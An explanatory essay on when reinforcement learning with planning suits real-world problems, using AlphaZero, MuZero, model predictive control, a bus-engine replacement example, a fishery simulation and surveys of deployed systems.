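# Which real-world problems suit reinforcement learning with planning

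## How reinforcement learning with planning works, and what games provide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives, either by trial and error or from records of past trials. Planning means using a model to compare possible futures before choosing an action. A model is anything that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action. A program can do either one alone. A satellite navigation system, for example, plans without learning. The programs that made the field famous used both to play board games.

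Game programs have always looked ahead. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces their basic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, in which a search function explores future moves and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Deep Blue used that design to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs took longer to beat top Go players. They improved first through Monte Carlo tree search, a 2006 method that samples lines of play instead of examining all of them, and then by combining that search with neural networks. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successors AlphaZero and MuZero learned without human games, and the MuZero team hoped that such methods would carry over to many real-world problems. Whether they do depends a great deal on what the games provided.

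### The decision problem

The Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand. Once per period, a maintenance manager checks whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, then keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and with probability one half the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and guarantees a low-mileage engine next period. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward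 one period away counts nine-tenths as much as the same reward today.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the engine got there. Whoever defines the state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. If engines that had once overheated wore out faster, the state would have to record past overheating as well as mileage. In chess, similarly, a picture of the board does not show whether a king may still castle or how often the position has occurred before, so AlphaZero's designers supplied those facts as separate inputs.

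The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from now on. Suppose the manager keeps a low-mileage engine for two periods, it wears out during the second, and the manager replaces it in the third. Those three periods contribute 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.5), or about 1.5, to the return. A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to an action, and the *value function* gives the average return from each state under a policy. Never replacing the engine has a value of about 3.45 from low mileage and 2 from high mileage. Keeping it at low mileage and replacing it at high mileage has values of 5.34 and 4.31, and no other policy does better.

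A manager who considered only the current period would never replace anything, since keeping a worn engine earns 0.2 and replacing it loses 0.5. The case for replacement lies entirely in later rewards, and the value function brings them into the present decision. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The quantity inside the braces is the *action value*, usually written Q. At high mileage, the action value of keeping is 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, about 4.08, and the action value of replacing is −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, about 4.31.

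With known probabilities and few states, a computer can find these values by dynamic programming, which applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. Reinforcement learning works from observed transitions instead, so it is useful when nobody can write down the probabilities or when there are too many states to sweep through. It commonly learns through a very large number of updates, each of which moves the estimate for a state a small step towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If all estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.1, then one period in which a low-mileage engine earns 1 and wears out raises the estimate for low mileage from 0 to 0.1.

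The engine needs a table with only two entries, but Rawat puts the number of legal positions at about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10¹⁷¹ in Go, so no program can store a table for either game. Programs instead use a neural network, which can estimate values for positions that were not in its training data. These estimates are imperfect, which is one reason to search ahead as well.

### One step of AlphaZero's search

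*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimating the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. AlphaZero uses the network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search rather than letting it pick moves on its own. During training, the search ran 800 simulated lines of play before every move.

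The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. Each branch stores the probability P that the network gave the move, the number n of simulations that have passed through the branch, and the average value Q of the positions those simulations reached. Each simulation has four steps.

**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest score

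Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all the branches from that position and c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. Take c = 1 and N = 12, with two possible moves. Move A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and n = 10. Its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.46 / 11, or about 0.59. Move B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.5 and n = 2, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 3.46 / 3, or about 0.98. The search explores B, although A has the better average so far, because the network rated B as promising and the search has hardly looked at it. This preference wears off. If B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would choose it seven times in a row, and then A's score would edge ahead.

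In the **expansion** step, the simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, and adds it. The rules of the game determine what that position is and which moves are legal there.

**Evaluation.** The network estimates the value of the new position and gives probabilities for the moves available from it. If the game has ended, the true result replaces the estimated value. Earlier programs often judged a position by simulating play from it to the end of the game, which Silver and Barreto (2022) call a rollout in *Simulation-based search*.

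In the **backup** step, the search goes back up the path and updates every branch on it with the new value. If the position reached through B has a value of 0.7 for the player choosing between A and B, then B's count rises from 2 to 3 and its average from 0.4 to 0.5.

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead picks a move at random in proportion to visits, for variety. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because one or two lucky evaluations can give a move a high average, but it collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search continues. Treating c as a constant is a slight simplification. In the original AlphaZero it grows slowly during the search, although *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a later program of the same family, keeps it fixed. With the settings published for MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and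 reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

The search also produces the training data. AlphaZero starts from random play and plays both sides of every game. After each game, training moves the network's value output towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the visit proportions from the search. Silver and Barreto describe this as alternating between *policy evaluation*, which improves the estimates of how good the current play is, and *policy improvement*, which uses those estimates to play better. A search guided by the network usually chooses better moves than the network alone. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a stronger network.

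AlphaZero trained for chess in nine hours on 44 million games, which 5,000 specialised chips generated. In 2017, it played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Bertsekas (2024) reports in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that other chess programs, including Stockfish, have since replicated the design's success.

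### MuZero: the same search without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game in three places: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise when a game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, argued that this kind of dependence had kept planning algorithms out of robotics and industrial control, where nobody has a complete rulebook. Their program, MuZero, replaces the rules with three learned functions:

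- The *representation* function turns past observations, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and estimates the move probabilities and the value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

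The search works as before, except that expansion uses the dynamics function where AlphaZero used the rules. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board. Deeper in the tree it has no such list, so it relies on the network having learned to give negligible probability to moves that never occur. It also has no signal for the end of a game, so a simulation can run past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

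In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model forward five steps using the actions taken, and compares the predictions with what followed. The model has to predict only rewards, values and move probabilities, so its hidden state does not have to contain a recognisable board. A similar model for the bus engine would have to predict future earnings from sensor readings, and could ignore anything irrelevant to those earnings.

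MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. However, its dynamics function was deterministic, meaning that it predicted a single next state for each action, and the method did not directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker. Strictly speaking, the bus engine also falls outside that first design, because it wears out at random. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work that includes a version for random environments and an application to video compression.

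### Planning a short way ahead

Engineers had a similar idea decades earlier, called model predictive control. Bertsekas dates it to the 1960s and 1970s, with important early uses in chemical plants. The controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, applies the first action, and discards the rest. At the next step it measures the system's new state and plans again. Starting each plan from a new measurement keeps small errors in the model from accumulating.

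In the engine example, a controller with a horizon of one period compares 0.2 for keeping a high-mileage engine with −0.5 for replacing it, and keeps it. With a horizon of two periods, keeping twice earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, while replacing and then keeping earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.40. The controller therefore replaces the engine, observes low mileage in the next period, and makes a new two-period plan, which starts with keeping. Planning two periods ahead is enough to find the best policy here, though the two options differ by only 0.02.

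The controller could reach the same answer with a single step of lookahead if it had the value function, because the values 5.34 and 4.31 already summarise everything beyond that step. A better evaluation can partly replace a deeper search, and vice versa. Bertsekas emphasises this, and treats AlphaZero and model predictive control as nearly the same architecture because both search a limited distance and then apply an estimate of what lies beyond. The main difference he notes is that AlphaZero plans against an opponent.

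The model usually comes from a different source too. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers of predictive controllers often write the model from first principles, and that they choose predictive control where measurements are scarce and expensive. Reinforcement learning has succeeded where a program can generate large amounts of data. If its model is right, a predictive controller can also be guaranteed to stay within limits, such as a maximum temperature, which is harder to achieve with reinforcement learning.

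### Planning in training and planning in use

Planning can happen when a program chooses an action, during training, or both, though people often credit a success to "planning" without saying which. In decision-time planning, the program searches before it acts, and this is the only planning a predictive controller does. Planning during training produces better examples for the network to learn from, and the finished policy may then act without searching. AlphaZero and MuZero plan at both times.

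Many successful systems never plan. They train in a simulator, a model that people have written from known rules, physics or replayed records, but the learning algorithm does not use it to look ahead. As Rawat explains, such an algorithm treats the simulator as a black box: it sends in an action, gets back a new state and a reward, and adjusts its policy. Once in use, the policy reacts to each situation directly. Researchers call these methods *model-free*, which is confusing because they may depend completely on a very detailed model.

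Dyna, a method from 1991, counts as planning only under a broad definition. It fits a model to real experience, then uses the model to generate extra practice for an ordinary learner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term *background planning* for methods in which an agent improves itself with a model while it is not interacting with the real environment, and researchers usually include Dyna among these methods. In the narrower sense, planning means comparing possible futures before choosing an action. Dyna does not do this, and instead practises in its model much as other programs practise in a simulator.

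| Method | Model | Plans in training? | Plans in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero with search switched off after training | Learned | Yes | No |
| Model predictive control | Usually written by engineers | Often has no training | Yes |
| Dyna | Learned | No, but practises in the model | No |
| Model-free learning in a simulator | Simulator, as a black box | No | No |

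Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much each use of planning contributes to MuZero's performance. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board, and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search only to produce training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. Doing both raised it to 90.3%, even though the finished policy then acted without any search. Also searching when choosing moves after training added the last ten points or so, and only Go and Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the program has to swing upright, gained strongly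 from it.

Bertsekas reads the record of game programs differently. He points out that AlphaZero does not play with its trained policy directly, because that policy is too inaccurate, and he reports a belief that long lookahead has contributed more to the success of such chess programs than the trained networks have. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bertsekas is writing mostly about chess, where one overlooked reply can lose a game, while in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues chose, a slightly inferior action does little harm. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the same difference between games when they tested MuZero. In Go it kept improving when given up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its searches in training. In Atari games the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with no real search. Because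 search takes computing time at every decision, it is worth testing whether a practical problem benefits from search after training.

A network may learn to look ahead even if nobody builds a search into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents with no built-in search, for which it had been unclear whether they planned when making decisions. So "does not plan in use" is safer as a description of how engineers built a system than of what happens inside the network.

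### What a board game provides

Very little in these algorithms is specific to games, but the conditions they were trained under were more specific to games. A board game automatically meets five of those conditions.

The rules of a game are known, so AlphaZero had a perfect model before it played its first game. However many moves ahead it simulated, it reached exactly the positions that the real game would have reached after the same moves. The bus manager has to estimate how fast engines wear, and any mistake in that estimate will affect every plan.

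Both players also see the whole board. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, distinguishes the complete state of the world from observations, the partial view an agent receives. In chess and Go, the two are practically the same once the program has the recent history of the game. The manager, by contrast, reads a mileage figure but cannot see a crack in the engine block.

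Games also provide a score. The rules determine the winner beyond dispute, and winning is exactly what the designers wanted the program to do. A maintenance budget is a less faithful measure because it may leave out the harm to passengers who miss a connection.

Games can also be restarted any number of times. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, played at nearly five million an hour. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. By contrast, a fleet of a hundred buses, each reviewed monthly, yields 1,200 decisions a year, and no one can go back in time to try the other option on the same engine. Even practice on the scale of the game programs leaves weaknesses, as adversaries trained to defeat very strong Go programs have since found ways to do so.

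Finally, mistakes in games do no harm. AlphaZero began by moving at random and lost an enormous number of games to itself, and the only expense was electricity. MuZero removed the need for rules inside the search, but its training still depended on exact rewards, unlimited restarts and harmless mistakes. These are hard to get outside games. World Labs wrote in June 2026 that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years had taken place in heavily constrained laboratory settings, with few objects and short tasks. A bus manager would have to run buses until they broke down to learn by experiment what happens when engines are never replaced.

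## What counts as success, and the criteria proposed so far

A problem can "suit" reinforcement learning in four senses. Suppose an engineer trains a policy to decide when a depot should replace its bus engines. The policy may beat the depot's current rule in a simulator, work in a trial on a few buses, stay in service for years, or leave people better off than the *incumbent* did. The incumbent is the controller, rule or human practice that the learned agent is meant to improve on. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the next. For instance, the depot might keep a policy for years because it cuts the maintenance budget, even though it strands more passengers than the old rule did.

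Many results described as "real-world" in papers come only from a simulator or a backtest, which scores a policy against historical records. In the field applications that Rawat surveyed, gains in simulations and backtests ranged from tens of percent to more than a hundred percent. Gains over an existing system in live use were mostly between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, although some were larger, including energy savings of 9% and 13% from a cooling controller at two sites. The two groups contain different systems, so the gap does not measure how much any one system's gain would shrink in live use, but it is still a reason to be cautious about large simulated gains.

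### How far a system has got

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded robotics research by where researchers had validated each method:

- **Level 0:** only in simulation
- **Level 1:** in limited laboratory conditions
- **Level 2:** in diverse laboratory conditions
- **Level 3:** in real operating conditions, but confined ones
- **Level 4:** in diverse and representative real operating conditions
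- **Level 5:** in commercial products

Walking on four legs was among the most mature skills, and several companies had built learned policies into robots for work such as industrial inspection. Researchers typically trained these policies in a simulator rather than having them plan, though some paired them with a conventional model-based controller. In 2024, reinforcement learning for city driving was still limited to simulation or strictly confined field tests.

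The grades depend on what researchers chose to report, often a single real-world trial, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their assessments can be subjective. The grades also don't account for how hard the task is. The scale has no level for the fourth sense of success, since a company can sell a robot that does its job worse than the machine or person it replaced.

The levels suit agents that act in the world themselves, but some useful agents don't. In *design-time use*, the agent produces an object, such as an algorithm or a chip layout, that people check before relying on it. In *run-time control*, the agent's decisions act directly on a working system. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to arrange the components of a chip without planning, is an example of design-time use. Its layouts go through the usual chip design and manufacturing steps, and the agent has no role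 once the chip is running. The cooling controller, which chooses new settings every five minutes, is an example of run-time control. A design agent can fail many times with little harm because engineers can discard a bad layout, whereas a bad cooling decision affects the people in the building.

### Hassabis's three criteria

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three features of a suitable problem: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective to optimise, and plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

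A search space is combinatorial when each answer combines many smaller choices, so the number of answers grows too fast to try them all. A typical protein could in theory fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far more than the number of positions in Go. Hassabis's general method is to learn a model of the space from data or simulation, then use it to guide a search towards the objective. He uses "model" loosely, to include AlphaGo's network for suggesting moves.

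Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview in *Daedalus*, give a less strict version of the criteria. People may be able to convert a problem into a search space even if it does not look like one at first, and the simulator may itself be learned. Hassabis also prefers "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. This makes a problem more worth solving but does not affect whether the method will solve it.

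These are criteria for AI in general. AlphaFold, his main example, learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out, not from trial and error. The criteria don't require a series of decisions or address the consequences of a wrong answer. The bus engine problem fails the first criterion because two states and two actions allow only four possible policies, which a manager could compare on paper. The size of the search space therefore helps to show whether a problem *needs* learning and search, which is a different question from whether they would work.

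### Tree search outside games

Hassabis said that many problems fit his recipe. For the AlphaZero family, Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) provide the broadest evidence on this claim in *Beyond games*. They searched five databases for papers on Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network, then followed citations to and from those papers. They included papers in English that applied the method to something other than a game and contained at least some validation. Their tables list about 130 papers. Eighteen are in chemistry, where the programs plan how to synthesise compounds or design new molecules. Others cover mobile networks, driving, factory scheduling and theorem proving.

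Most of these problems were still rather like board games, with separate steps, a limited set of actions, a definite end and no randomness in what followed an action. The large majority of the programs also used a ready-made model instead of learning one. When a problem was continuous, such as controlling a car's acceleration, researchers usually divided time and actions into steps. The computing requirements were often modest. Many teams used one high-end consumer processor and graphics card, and a few used laptops.

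Kemmerling and colleagues recorded features of each problem, such as its rewards, horizon and actions, and details of the algorithm, but not whether anyone had put the system to use. Their review therefore has no figure for how many applications moved beyond simulation. They also left out papers that only reused an included method for a similar purpose. That made sense for a review of algorithms, but repeated use is one of the better signs that a method is practical. In papers that compared the approaches, guided search tended to beat both model-free learning and search without a neural network. The reviewers warn that this could be publication bias, since researchers are less likely to publish a comparison that their method lost.

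Some teams used search only in training and then let the policy act alone. In some applications there was no time to search before each decision, and in others searching did not improve the results much. The review is good evidence that researchers can pose a wide range of problems as tree search and solve them in the first sense of success, but it leaves open whether the solutions succeed in the other three senses.

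### Nine challenges, and what happened when researchers simulated them

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, started from the obstacles instead. They named nine:

1. learning on a live system from few samples
2. delays in sensing, acting or receiving rewards
3. states and actions with many dimensions
4. constraints that the system should never, or only rarely, violate
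5. important facts that the agent cannot observe, which may look like randomness or change over time
6. several objectives at once, or a poorly specified reward
7. the need to act quickly
8. learning from fixed records of another policy's decisions
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

A program that recommended medical treatments would face most of these. Patient records are limited, a treatment may take months to show its effect, allergies rule out some drugs, and doctors need to understand the advice.

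The team built simulated versions of every challenge except the last. They then trained two leading model-free algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, neither of which plans, on four tasks. These were swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and making a simple walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each algorithm was trained for 30,000 episodes, or runs of the task, and the team repeated this five times.

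For the first challenge, they measured how much reward an algorithm gave up while it was still learning. If the best final policy earns R* per episode and the algorithm takes K episodes to settle, its normalised regret is

(K · R* − total reward over those K episodes) / R*

Suppose the best policy earns 1,000 points per episode, and an algorithm averages 400 points over the 2,000 episodes it takes to settle. Its regret is 1,200, meaning it lost as many points as the best policy would earn in 1,200 episodes. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time, but on a real machine it could mean weeks of poor output. D4PG had lower regret than DMPO on all four tasks.

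In tests with delays of up to 20 time steps, both algorithms performed worse the longer their actions or observations were delayed. Delayed rewards did less harm. On most tasks, performance didn't drop significantly until the delay reached 100 steps, probably because an algorithm can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, but on the humanoid task it fell quickly.

A large number of variables did not always make a task harder to learn. Adding random, irrelevant variables to the state sometimes slowed learning, but the algorithms still reached their best performance on every task except the humanoid. The four-legged robot, with 78 observed variables, also learned faster than the walker with 18, because it is harder to knock over.

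To test constraints, the team counted violations by an agent that had no incentive to avoid them. Violations were more common under tighter limits and tended to cluster at certain moments, such as when the cart was swinging back and forth.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' most worrying result was that the agents failed quickly when a task combined several challenges, even when each disturbance was mild. Real systems usually have several of these problems at once, so testing one at a time probably makes algorithms look more robust than they are.

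*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey focused on systems that interact with people, has two main concerns. One is still scarce data, even though algorithms have changed since 2021 and the team already thought then that planning with a learned model was a promising way to learn from fewer samples. The other is that the setting may change so much that designers have to revise the algorithm and deploy it again.

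### What deployed systems have in common

Rawat examined systems that firms had deployed and found a fairly consistent profile. The same kind of decision recurs very often and leaves dense records, including the probability with which the system chose each action. The learner controls one narrow part of a larger system, such as the settings of an existing bidding rule. The firm already has a strong existing method, so the aim is a small, reliable gain. Mistakes are limited and reversible, ideally with a trusted *fallback controller* that takes over when the learned agent has no acceptable action. The firm can also measure the result with some kind of live experiment.

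Meta's advertising system learned from about 1.2 billion recorded steps, a million times what the hundred-bus fleet would produce in a year. Not every system needs that much data. The cooling controller collected only about ten thousand examples a month, and Rawat observes that systems with little data tend to have narrow, heavily constrained actions.

Among important fields, finance appears only in backtests, and healthcare and macroeconomic policy do not appear at all. Rawat's explanation is that people in these fields cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions, often cannot assign decisions at random, and do not get fast, plentiful feedback. Nearly all the confirmed deployments come from a few large technology companies. The exception is a budget hotel chain, which reduced the agent's action to a single average discount that its managers could understand.

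Only one confirmed deployment in the survey, MuZero-RC, used model-based planning. MuZero-RC is a version of MuZero that sets how heavily each video frame is compressed. It searched during training, but its designers then removed the search for speed. By Rawat's account, then, no confirmed deployment ran a tree search once deployed.

That finding has limits. Rawat's chapter excludes game engines, robotics, and the later training of language models, apart from one language-model example that Rawat treats as a separate kind of evidence. The count also depends on how planning is defined. The ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers to passengers partly by estimating how valuable each driver's next location will be, and the cooling controller predicts the consequences of many possible settings before picking one. Both look ahead in a limited way, so a broader definition might include them. Industrial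 plants have also used model predictive control, a planning method, for decades, usually without reinforcement learning. Few systems seem to combine a learned policy with deep search at the moment of decision, as AlphaZero does.

### Where the lists disagree

| | Hassabis | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Rawat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible actions or answers | Should be massive | A source of difficulty | Kept small by giving the agent a narrow role |
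| Objective | Clear | Often multiple or poorly specified | Measurable in a live experiment |
| Data | Plentiful, or replaced by a good simulator | Scarce on live systems | Dense records with action probabilities |
| Mistakes | Not mentioned | Constraints apply even during learning | Limited and reversible |
| Incumbent | Not mentioned | May supply the records | Strong, and remains in place |

The lists differ in the first row because Hassabis describes problems that a program can solve, while the other two describe systems that people can put to use. In design-time use, a huge number of possible answers helps, because people have probably missed some good ones and can check whatever the program finds. In run-time control, the agent could get any extra action wrong, so engineers have good reason to restrict the actions available. A problem can easily meet Hassabis's criteria without being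 suitable for deployment, or the reverse. For example, choosing a sequence of drugs for a patient involves a vast number of combinations, but a hospital cannot try them freely.

Criteria drawn from successes also have a selection problem. Suppose nine out of ten successful projects had dense records. We would learn little from this if the same share of failed projects had them too, which is hard to check because firms seldom publish their failures. Some of Rawat's profile may also follow from how he chose his cases. He counts a deployment as confirmed only if its documentation covers the safeguards and how the firm measured the effects, so his list could not include a system whose effects nobody measured. Strong incumbents may be common in his cases because large technology companies have already tuned most of their systems.

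Dulac-Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem by introducing each difficulty deliberately and observing its effect, but they do so only in simulation, so their experiments cannot show which difficulties stop real projects. The most trustworthy criteria are probably those with a clear mechanism behind them. For example, standard methods for estimating how a new policy would have performed require the probability of each recorded action. If a firm's records omit those probabilities, the methods lack a necessary input, regardless of how many successful projects kept good records. The case for requiring a strong incumbent is weaker because it rests mostly on the pattern among successful projects.

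## Whether one decision changes the next

A decision problem has *sequential structure* when an action changes later situations and affects reward partly through those changes. The bus engine problem has this structure because the benefits of replacing the engine come only in later periods. If the manager also chose a colour for the engine cover, that choice would last for years but never affect earnings, so planning ahead for it would gain nothing.

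Several kinds of problem resemble this one but have simpler solutions:

- **Prediction followed by a fixed rule.** The depot forecasts tomorrow's passengers and sends a double-decker if it expects more than 60. Every bus is back by night, so the choice has no effect on the day after. The difficulty is all in the forecast.
- **A bandit problem**, in which the choices are independent but the program has to learn which one pays best. The depot tries three posters to see which sells the most day passes. Showing a poster changes what the depot knows, but not who walks past next.
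- **A one-off optimisation.** The depot assigns 100 drivers to 100 shifts with known costs. The number of possible assignments is enormous, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best one.

Reinforcement learning can be applied to any of these problems, but it then has to learn from noisy data that today's action has no later effect, which the depot's staff could have specified at the start.

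### Two checks on the data

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that Facebook built for training reinforcement learning on records from its own products. The team had found that engineers new to the method could easily prepare data that didn't fit it, which wasted tuning effort and sometimes gave live users worse results. The platform therefore includes a tool that screens a problem before any training.

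The tool trains a neural network on the records to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then replaces one input at a time with its average value and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they get no worse, that input probably doesn't matter.

The first check tests how well a model predicts the next state when some of its inputs are hidden. If hiding the action doesn't make the predictions worse, the action has no visible influence on what follows, and the engineers should reconsider how they defined the action. If hiding the state features doesn't make the predictions worse either, the problem is not sequential.

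The second check is whether at least one state feature both responds to the action and helps predict reward. Mileage would pass, unlike the colour of the engine cover. If no state feature predicts reward, the problem reduces to a bandit, and estimating the average return of each action is enough.

Gauci and colleagues reported that the checks caught many badly defined problems, but the checks are heuristics and can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. For example, if a depot had always replaced worn engines and kept the rest, the action could be inferred from the mileage, so hiding either one might look harmless.

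Facebook switched from prediction to a sequential method for deciding which notifications to send. The old system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or interact meaningfully with it, combined the predictions into a score, and used the score to filter notifications. This missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The new system estimated the long-term value of sending and of not sending each notification, with a penalty for each one sent, and compared the two. It was model-free and did not plan in training or in use. At first it did no better than the old system, but it began to do better as Facebook retrained it daily on data from its own decisions.

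The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of accounting for long-term effects, because the new system also measured what sending added over not sending, which the old score did not. A bandit method could have measured this too.

### A fishery without foresight

Rawat simulated a fishery in which ignoring the future is disastrous. With a stock of s, the fish population grows by

0.4 · s · (1 − s/10)

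per period, give or take some random variation, and the catch is then subtracted. At the capacity of 10 the stock doesn't grow at all. Growth peaks at 1 per period when the stock is 5, so 1 is the largest catch that the fishery can sustain. A catch of h earns 2h − 0.1h², which is 1.9 for a catch of 1 and about 2.8 for a catch of 1.5, the most that the simulation allows.

A short-sighted agent takes 1.5 units every period. Without random variation, the stock falls from 10 to 8.5, then to 7.5, 6.8 and 6.1. It can't recover, because the catch exceeds the fastest possible growth by half a unit. After about 15 periods the stock is gone, and from then on the agent earns about a sixth of what the best policy would.

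Rawat ran each agent for 500 periods, with twenty repetitions, and compared its earnings with those of an optimal policy given the true equation.

| Agent | Plans in use? | Average loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, takes 1.5 | No | 753 |
| Fixed cautious catch of 0.5 | No | 447 |
| Q-learning, a model-free method | No | about 275 |
| Planner with an estimated model | Yes | about 15 |

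The planner started with the correct form of the equations, which gave it a large advantage. It only had to estimate the growth rate, capacity, price and cost from its own experience, and it computed a new policy every 25 periods. Rawat designed the experiment to favour such methods. The gap between 15 and 275 therefore comes from having the right equations as well as from planning.

The short-sighted agent earned more than the optimal policy while the stock lasted, which is the most worrying detail for safety. A trial that stopped after ten periods would have favoured the agent that did worst over 500. When a system ignores how one decision changes the next, its early results can look excellent because it is using up something that later rewards depend on.

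### How far ahead to look

Even when the future matters, a short look ahead may be enough. In the MuZero experiments discussed earlier, Hamrick and colleagues also varied how deep the model could search during training. They limited the depth to one, two, three or five steps, or set no limit, and kept the number of simulations the same. Then they tested the trained network without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search helped in both.

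Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on a small set of mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below what they would have achieved by training directly on the new mazes. The researchers also noted that popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so it would be risky to conclude that shallow planning is enough everywhere.

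In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to explain why the same algorithms master some tasks and fail completely at others. They assembled 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, other video games and small grid puzzles, and used a program to list every state and transition in each. Some had tens of millions of states. These lists let them compute exact answers to compare with the performance of PPO and DQN, two widely used model-free algorithms.

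"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" examined 155 environments. In 104 of them, a program could act optimally by working out how well each action would turn out if every later action were random, and then choosing the best. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

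The bus engine shows how this can fail. Suppose a manager with a worn engine assumes that a coin toss will settle every later decision. Keeping the engine is then worth 0.94 and replacing it 0.70, so the manager wrongly keeps it. Replacement looks bad because half of the new engines would be thrown away at the very next decision. If the manager instead assumes that the next action will also be chosen well, and that coin tosses will settle only the decisions after it, keeping is worth 1.05 and replacing 1.28, so two steps of lookahead are enough to make the right choice.

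Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty. Their simple algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. It repeats this at every step of the task. If there are A actions to choose from, the *effective horizon* is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

where m_k is the smallest number of continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, if one step of lookahead needs nine continuations per action, that option gives 1 + log₃ 9 = 3. The number of steps the algorithm needs grows in proportion to A^H, so a small H means an easy problem even if the task itself is long.

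The effective horizon is about as long as the task if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, but it is short if every correct action earns one. It stays short even if all those rewards arrive together at the end, because a correct first action still raises the average total when random actions follow. Late rewards are therefore not necessarily an obstacle, but a problem is harder when a good decision leads to reward only if many later decisions are good too.

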